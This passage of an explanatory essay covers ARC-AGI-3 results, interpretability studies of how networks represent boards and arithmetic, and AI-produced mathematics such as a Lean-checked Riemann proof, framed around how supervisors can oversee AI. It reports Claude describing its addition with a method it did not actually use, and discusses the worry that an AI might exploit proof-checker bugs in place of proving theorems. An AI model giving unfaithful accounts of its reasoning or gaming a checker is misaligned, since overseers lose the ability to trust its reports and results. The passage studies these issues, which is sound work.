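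In July 2026 OpenAI objected to ARC-AGI-3 on similar grounds. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised its history when it ran out of space. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI also estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above typical human play.

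Chollet accepted part of this. The Decoder reported that he ruled out software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but thought it fair to use general settings available to any customer.

Zeng and colleagues did build software for the test, and their results show how much the software around a model can affect its performance. Their system has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this system, two Claude models together reached 99% on the public games in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. The developers could study those games while they built the system, and they reran low-scoring games on a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. But the models' parameters had not changed, so much of the ability to form and test a theory of a game must already have been in them, even though they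 did not use it unprompted.

By September they no longer needed such help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on games that were not public, using OpenAI's general settings for keeping its reasoning. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to win. In its notes, Astra recorded the objects, their positions and the rules governing them in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. This is close to what Queloz and Beckmann mean by a mental model.

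The May failures have therefore largely gone from the strongest models, in these games at least. Scores still depend a good deal on the set-up:

| Model | Standard set-up | Keeping its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Under the standard set-up, a model's notes are the only part of its thinking that it keeps between moves, so the gap measures how well it takes notes. A person who forgot every thought between moves would have trouble too. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with this limit. Anyone who deploys a model in unfamiliar software should expect its ability to vary with what it can remember.

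Much larger failures persist among weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, score similarly on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Going by the table, the difference is too large for the set-up alone to explain. The ARC-AGI-2 scores gave no reason to expect it, and a supervisor who picks a cheaper model based on its test results has only that kind of evidence.

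AI systems can improve on these low scores, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3. It was built on a freely available Chinese model and ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system tests its guesses in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas.

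### Repairs that spread and repairs that don't

A rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months could mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar things, or that developers have trained them on many small grid games. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to show which. In the Go experiments, training against one kind of ring did not protect the programs from the next. Astra, however, had very little trouble with the ARC-AGI-3 games it had not seen, even though people made each one by hand with its own mechanics. If progress on ARC-AGI-3 had come from similarly narrow fixes, Astra should have struggled with those games.

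Training on similar games could still have helped, because all the games are played in turns on a grid, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. ARC Prize says that the games do not capture the complexity of the real world and that a perfect score is not proof of general intelligence. A manager who takes over a failing department also has to work out the rules and goals, but the people there react to being studied, and there may be no definite way to succeed. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as discovering rules that somebody else has written.

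## What the inside of a network shows

Researchers who change a task can see whether a network still succeeds, but they have to guess from its answers how it reached them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculation itself. This is easier with a network than with a brain, because researchers can record every number the network computes, change any of them and run it again.

### Probes and interventions

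A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can check whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a text mentions a bridge. They train a much simpler program, called a probe, on activations from many texts labelled "bridge" or "no bridge", then test it on those from new texts.

A linear probe multiplies each activation x by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

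w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A positive total means "bridge". If the activations are 3 and 1, the weights 2 and −1, and the constant −4, the total is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so the probe's output is "bridge".

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers also intervene by changing the activations partway through a calculation and checking whether the output changes to match.

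### A network that tracks a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of Othello. The network received only the list of squares where players had placed discs, not the board or the rules. Players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

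The network's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games. When researchers retrained it without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, it chose illegal moves in those games only 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong on the trained network, only a little better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained one. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, got 1.7% wrong, or about one square per board. It still got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so it wasn't working out the board by itself.

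Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed. The network's predicted moves mostly fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method also worked for positions that can't occur in a real game and so could not have been in the training data.

The linear probes did poorly because the researchers had used the wrong labels. *Emergent World Representations* labelled discs black or white, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents them by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes could read the board almost perfectly. The earlier results had suggested that the network stored the board in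 some complicated form, but a failed probe may mean only that researchers looked for the wrong thing.

A network can also represent something well without using it for every purpose. For example, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network's earlier training did not help it learn labels for positions. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), the philosophers behind the compression account of understanding, also describe signs that an Othello network relies less on its representation of the board near the end of a game. With few squares left, simpler rules of thumb may be enough to find a legal move.

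### From a table to a rule

If the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6, four days after day 5 is day 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2. This is addition modulo 7, and its complete table has 7 × 7 = 49 entries. Someone who has memorised only 15 of them needs the rule to work out the other 34.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

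The network had learned to represent numbers as turns around a circle. In the version with seven days, 5 is five sevenths of a turn and 4 is four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which is one full turn plus two sevenths. A full turn ends where it started, which has the same effect as subtracting 7, so the answer is 2.

The network stores each turn as a sine and a cosine, and combines two turns with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score of

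cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer scores 1, and every wrong answer scores less. The number k sets how many times we go around the circle as c runs from 0 to 113. If k is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network avoids this near-tie by adding up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

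Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the calculation. The network performed much worse when they removed any of the five components, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

They also found that the jump was less sudden than it looked. The rule began to form after about 1,400 passes, but the network kept failing on new sums until it started to lose its memorised answers, around pass 9,400. During those 8,000 passes, researchers could have seen the rule developing inside the network but not in its test results.

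The network lost its memorised answers because the researchers penalised large parameter values, and the rule works with smaller values than memorising needs. The penalty works much like the weight on simplicity in Queloz and Beckmann's formula. Without it or some similar pressure, the network never moved on from memorising. When the researchers trained the network on enough of the sums, it no longer went through a long period of succeeding only on those it had seen.

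This network clearly replaced a table with a rule, but it can only add whole numbers from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more mechanisms on much harder tasks.

### Concepts in larger models

In a large language model, a single activation usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers separate these things with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the list of activations into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Ideally, each entry, or "feature", stands for one thing.

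In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affects what the model writes, but a test this far outside its normal range can't show exactly what it does in an ordinary conversation.

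Large models also use methods that resemble the small network's rule. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text with a fixed line width, it has to predict when to start a new line. Other Anthropic researchers found that it does this partly by rotating its representation of the number of characters in the current line relative to its representation of the line width.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

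In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined whether four language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, use a general method for arithmetic. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the individual units, or neurons, that mattered most to the answer.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. Several neurons like this can together pick out the answer. If another neuron makes answers ending in 8 more likely, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and a third neuron could single out 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind and called the result a "bag of heuristics".

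They also switched off all the neurons that followed one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and fell less on other problems. Other rules presumably made up for some of the loss. In one model, switching off just the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero.

The smaller Llama model handled most of the roughly 500,000 possible additions in which both numbers and the answer lie between 0 and 1,000. It did so with 3,200 neurons, so it wasn't looking up each answer in a table. But the mechanism isn't a reliable rule either, because the models still made mistakes, apparently when the neurons boosted the right answer too weakly. The researchers could follow the training of only one model, and it showed no sign of grokking. The narrow rules were already its main mechanism at the earliest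 stage they studied, and developed gradually from there.

The models may have had little chance to learn the method taught in schools. They received a number such as 226 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas reasoning models can now write out their working. A person who had to answer immediately might also rely on rough size and last digits.

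In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the answer was around 92, while others worked out that it must end in 5. If the estimate is within 5 of the true answer, the answer must be 95, the only number from 87 to 97 that ends in 5. This is closer to a general method than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, but it depends on a good estimate.

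When asked how it had got the answer, however, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The explanation was sound arithmetic and led to the right answer, so a supervisor who checked both would have found nothing wrong. Researchers found the mismatch only because they had traced the model's calculation.

Later work found that the Othello network also uses a patchwork of many local rules to update its model of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. Narrow rules can therefore combine to model a board accurately, at least in most positions.

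### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point in the picture and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The second has the same design, but the researchers trained it to copy the first one's picture, using the standard method for neural networks.

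The two networks were very different inside. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer and remained in later layers, and separate parts handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one connection could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing a connection distorted the whole picture.

The researchers call the trained network's organisation a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network draws the two sides separately when one pattern would do for both, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that large language models may have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 every time when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both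 right, but its answers can't show whether it has a single method of counting or separate ones that all work.

The skulls are good evidence that networks can perform identically but be organised differently inside, because the networks give the same output for every possible input. They are weaker evidence about language models. Picbreeder's visitors had favoured symmetrical pictures long before anyone bred a skull, whereas the other network was trained on a single picture and never had to use symmetry for anything else. A model trained on a huge variety of text has more to gain from reusing what it learns. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a fractured representation, and they present their claim about large models as a hypothesis.

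Kumar and colleagues expected fractured models to perform poorly at the frontiers of knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from. That prediction does not fit mathematics in 2026 well, because AI systems have solved open problems there. Either the newer systems are less fractured, or fracture matters less than they feared when a system can make many attempts and check them.

### Grades of understanding

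Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model can have understanding and still use shortcuts. They propose three grades of understanding, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a network.

| What the model understands | What researchers look for | A clear example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | One feature that responds to many descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
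| Facts about the world | Links between features, which may change with the situation | The Othello network's record of the board |
| Principles | A compact method that replaces many memorised cases | The small network's rule for modular addition |

All three can occur in one model, alongside memorised text and crude rules of thumb, and several may contribute to the same answer. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, and the name makes basketball in particular more likely. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

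Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its content is absurd, for example if it concludes that some apples are institutions. A test that used only sensible arguments would therefore overestimate how well the models reason logically.

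A 2025 experiment by Merullo and colleagues supports the general picture. They removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. So some of what it had learned was shared across many tasks, and some was closer to a collection of separate entries.

The evidence for principles is the thinnest, because the best example comes from a network that can do only one kind of sum. Griggs and Cox's card puzzle suggests that people also mix principles with shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler account that covers more cases. GPT-6 Astra's compact notes on the rules of new games suggest that it may be starting to do the same. But the notes may not match how the model works, since Claude's account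 of how it adds numbers differs from the method it uses.

Beckmann and Queloz's most important conclusion for a supervisor is that even broad success can't show whether a model is using a few general principles or many shortcuts. They therefore think such success doesn't justify the trust people would place in a person with the same record.

### Looking for something nobody has a name for

Researchers have to know the right answers before they can train a probe. Li and colleagues could look for the Othello board because they knew what was on it. Researchers can't do the same for an idea that no person has had, because nobody can label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but people still have to recognise what each feature stands for. Beckmann and Queloz expect that some features will not match any human concept, and Nikankin and colleagues could not make sense of some of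 the neurons they failed to classify.

These methods are therefore best at finding understanding that resembles our own. If researchers looked inside an advanced mathematical system and found no structure they recognized, they could not conclude from this that it understood less than they did. The system might be relying on thousands of shortcuts, or it might have a model of the subject that they did not know how to look for.

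Researchers can also see structure that isn't there. Some have found seemingly meaningful features in networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. This is one reason to compare results with an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did, and to intervene on a model before concluding that it uses what a probe detects.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the most complete explanations are of small networks or short sums. Researchers can show that a model's arithmetic is a patchwork of methods, but they can't record and edit human brain activity in anything like this detail, so they can't examine the arithmetic of the model's human supervisor in the same way.

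## AI-produced mathematics in 2026: correct results that people do not yet understand

Anyone can examine the mathematics that an advanced mathematical system produces, though researchers can't yet look inside the system to see how much it understands. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three a year were solved, with no mention of AI. In 2026, thirteen were solved by the end of November, including three that Wikipedia had not yet listed, and AI had a part in all thirteen. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians now know is true, although they can't say why.

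### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof is a series of steps in a language with fixed rules. For example, part of the definition of addition is the rule n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1 and 4 is 3 + 1, the rule gives

2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof matches a rule or a definition. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. The check requires no understanding of what a number is, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or how they found them. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, all that matters in theory about its proof is that it exists.

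People still have to check that the formal statement is correct. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists questions to ask about an AI-generated proof, starting with whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. An expert can easily spot a misstatement of Fermat's last theorem that lets the numbers be zero, because the whole statement takes two lines of code. But a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

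The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably leave some group off the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove.

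OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its October results, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked that proof.

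The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding them, and his team investigated several in August. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes the worry that an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a bug because this is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an agent do so unless asked to.

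Breitner responded by supervising Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem (assuming that standard set theory is consistent). The official kernel checked that proof. People also use checkers that other people wrote independently in other programming languages, so they don't rely only on an AI-written program to check an AI's work. A false proof would have to get past all of the checkers.

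### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part is ½. If so, the number of primes up to any given point stays as close as possible to a smooth estimate. Pagel mentions that computers had already confirmed the first 12 trillion cases, so hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, but mathematicians could not explain why it should hold.

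Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the problem with Claude. He guided the work by analogy with a simpler setting, and Claude worked out much of the rest in a branch of number theory Alpöge did not know well. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote, as quoted by McBurnett. On November 20 Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

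People could find out what the code proved despite its length. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, just two of them contain the whole claim. One of the theorems is the expert-vetted version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one.

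Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the first checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that every file compiled without errors and that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the entire proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted a copy of the proof with all runnable code removed, so that nothing hidden in the files could interfere.

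*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted he was joking when he said a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the true figure is about 60,000. Even 60,000 pages is far too long for anyone to read. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", which McBurnett quotes from a news report four days after the release.

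Alpöge's announcement also prompted Alessandro Masullo to release his own attempt at the same hypothesis that day, a year earlier than planned. He had written the 940-page proof without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, mentions that one expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, other readers had used AI models to find problems in it. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 false statements, and that one crucial step was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the argument assumed what it was meant to prove. The machine's proof was correct, even though experts could read only Masullo's.

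Shorter versions of the Alpöge proof appeared within days, nearly all of them written with AI:

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | about 17 million lines | Nothing |
| "Readable" Lean rewrite by Anthropic staff and Claude | about 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| "Compact" edition of the rewrite | about 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide in English | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
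| Jimmie Adriazola's account in English | 73 pages | Some steps, which it identifies |

Someone reading eight hours a day at ten seconds a line could finish the 300,000-line version in about three and a half months, compared with sixteen years for the original, but would still have to work out the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the 265-page guide a work in progress. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality but doesn't yet prove that inequality. By December 1 there was enough to say about the proof for the number theorist Jack Thorne to lecture on it to hundreds of people in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

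### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

People understand the year's results on fluids much better. On September 8, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released proofs that solutions to several fluid equations can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The strategy, which came from earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, is to add small ripples to a flow so that the larger motion amplifies them until they dominate, and then to repeat the process with finer ripples.

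By November the two had removed the outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The first is a proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, in a paper that people can read. The Navier–Stokes proof is second. Its paper needs more work, but the plan is clear. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The Riemann proof is last, and it existed only in Lean.

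OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes solution, also from September, came with a written paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares them and concludes that the two proofs do not correspond. If so, the code does not guarantee that the paper's explanation of why the theorem is true is correct. The paper also argues that guaranteeing a faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That would rule out a method that always works, though people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

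A theorem that Lean has checked still holds despite the mismatch, as long as its formal statement is right. But someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be learning an argument that nobody has verified. Similarly, Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but explained its answer with a method it had not used. The English guides to the Riemann proof will need the same comparison with the code.

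A problem from physics can leave more for people to judge. For example, to solve one of the Clay Institute's problems, mathematicians must show that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined and has a "mass gap", meaning its particles can't be arbitrarily light. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a formal definition of the theory, but experts have to judge whether that definition matches what physicists mean by the theory.

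### Tao's forecast

In March, Tao compared AI systems to jumping machines that can't hold on partway up a wall and jump again. He also said that the Riemann hypothesis, which an AI helped to prove eight months later, would probably need new mathematics.

The forecast about new mathematics may still prove right. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other fields. This suggests that many of the proof's ingredients already existed. But the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it, and according to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks the real lesson is that mathematics still lacks the right concepts. Nobody can say how much of the proof is new until people understand it better.

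Tao's claim about cumulative depth has held up less well. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for weeks, and ideas from early October became steps in the final argument, which is the kind of cumulative progress Tao said AI could not make. But Alpöge was there to carry ideas from one attempt to the next, so Claude may not have been able to do this alone. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a smaller new result. The Riemann proof therefore fits another prediction from the March interview, which Patel summarises as "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer".

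OpenAI's October results are harder to reconcile with what Tao said. According to a Quanta report that Torres summarises, most came from a single prompt, so no mathematician was there to preserve the system's progress. Many are probably much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, but they are far harder than the neglected problems that AI was solving in March.

Tao was not alone in underestimating AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Yudkowsky adds that AI's earlier successes could have been a biased sample, since some famous problems might happen to be easy for machines. That explanation is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a test of AI decades in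 advance.

### Whether an unreadable proof is enough

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without grasping why the theorem was true. They think a real solution needs both, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was only an answer. They say much the same about the Riemann proof. They also value proofs because readers can, in principle, go through the reasons themselves instead of taking someone's word for them.

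Dozens of people checked the Riemann proof for themselves by running the software. This is more independent than trusting Alpöge, but agreement between their runs doesn't explain why the result holds. Whether to call it a proof is partly a question about the word, and the larger disagreement is over how much a correct answer is worth without the reasons for it.

Cohn thinks a correct result is worth very little if people don't understand it, because understanding and usefulness are inseparable. People who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they tend to ask the wrong questions and get unhelpful answers. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about sums of whole numbers. He says that even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully.

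But Mochizuki's readers can't tell whether the proof is valid, which is a separate reason not to build on it. A Lean proof would remove that doubt. The Riemann hypothesis was also clearly useful as a bare fact. Pagel notes that mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that on November 20 all of those theorems became unconditional. Cohn could answer that those theorems are useful because people already understood them, and that almost everyone believed the hypothesis anyway. So the example shows that an unexplained result can complete work that people understand, but not that people could do without the understanding.

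Tao is more tolerant of messy proofs. In a July lecture, summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he described solving a problem as a series of stages. People or machines find a proof and verify it, somebody explains it, other mathematicians start to use it, and eventually it gets into textbooks. AI is good at finding and verifying proofs. Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for the later work, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him.

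People began this later work on the Riemann proof at once, despite its length. In October, Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) had also proposed an experiment in using AI to improve people's understanding of a subject rather than replace it.

Some results may not get this attention. Hundreds of people will work on the Riemann hypothesis without pay, but few will volunteer to tidy up the three-hundredth result in a mass release, especially when, as Cohn says, mathematicians get less credit for improving a discovery than for making it. Tao also worries that a premature answer could spoil a good problem. Five days before the Navier–Stokes announcements, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem had little direct bearing on weather forecasting or other applications. He saw its value in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it, and thought a mostly AI-generated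 solution might make it less likely to lead to further advances.

Tao said in July that a big reason for AI's success in mathematics is that people have spent centuries producing good definitions and textbooks. If people don't understand and explain the results of 2026, future systems may have less of that material to learn from, unless they learn to produce it themselves.

The declaration that Tao signed with 24 other Fields medallists describes problem-solving as "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Queloz and Beckmann's account of why people care about understanding implies that such a sign is reliable only while nobody can produce a solution without understanding. The proxy has now clearly failed for the readers, who got a solution without the insight. It is a separate question whether the system that found the solution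 also lacks that insight.

### Whether the AI understood its proof

A person who wrote a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would understand a great deal of number theory. A correct proof is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a system that works with a proof checker, because the checker makes trial and error far more effective. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and each attempt at a step is valid half the time. If the system writes the whole proof without checking, the chance that every step is valid is 1/2¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰. If it can check each step and try again after a failure, it will need about 200 attempts in total.

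This can't be the whole explanation. A checker can reject invalid steps, but it can't pick out the useful ones from the endless valid steps that lead nowhere. Somebody had to choose intermediate results that would add up to a proof. Alpöge chose the general direction, but he credits Claude with many of the ideas that surprised him most. That is some evidence of understanding, although it depends on his account, and he is an Anthropic employee who was closely involved and says he hasn't mastered all of the mathematics himself.

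From the original to the compact edition, the code shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. Several accounts treat understanding as a kind of compression, but the shorter versions are not clearly better evidence of it, because much of the original was padding. Landymore quotes Alpöge as betting that "most is unnecessary", and a program can remove repetition without understanding the proof. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests a more demanding measure, the length of a proof relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. By that measure, Claude's most impressive achievement would be finding a new concept that made the proof short and was useful elsewhere too.

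Claude's written explanation was poor. One version of the proof began Theorem 1 with the observation that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½. Alpöge had been making the text long for fun, so this is hardly a fair test, but the fault is common. Tao, quoted by McBurnett, calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. Knowing which steps are interesting is part of understanding an argument, so the fault may partly reflect a lack of understanding. It may also come from training that rewards correct proofs much more than readable ones.

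Reuse of the method would be stronger evidence. The proof already covers a large family of functions related to zeta. Within ten days, Axiom extended the method to more families, though the extension still relied on three published theorems that had not been formalised. This shows that the argument contains something general. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because other people and systems took part.

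A good test of Claude's understanding would be to ask where its proof fails when zeta is replaced by another function. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as zeta but also has zeros off the line, so the proof can't work for it. A system that understood the proof could say which step breaks down and why. Textbooks give the general reason but not the exact step in a new proof, so memory alone wouldn't be enough. Experts could also ask for a two-page sketch and see whether another mathematician could rebuild the argument from it. This is close to the test Klowden and Tao proposed in March, that an author should be able to explain and defend the work. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Claude, so it is still unclear how well it understands the proof.

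### Why checked mathematics is unusually easy to oversee

The people who certified the Riemann proof had to understand the question, which was in a library that experts had reviewed, and trust the checkers. It would have made no difference if Claude had understood the proof far better than they did, or not at all. The case therefore strongly supports the checking argument and gives no support to the depth argument.

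It is also about as favourable a case as a supervisor could hope for. The checkers would have rejected the proof if any step in its 17 million lines had been invalid. A persuasive style could not have helped a bad proof, as it can when people rate answers. Anyone could repeat the checks, and nobody would have been harmed if they had taken a year. Conditions are often worse even within mathematics, because people may have to review thousands of lines just to be sure that the question is stated correctly, as with the Hodge conjecture.

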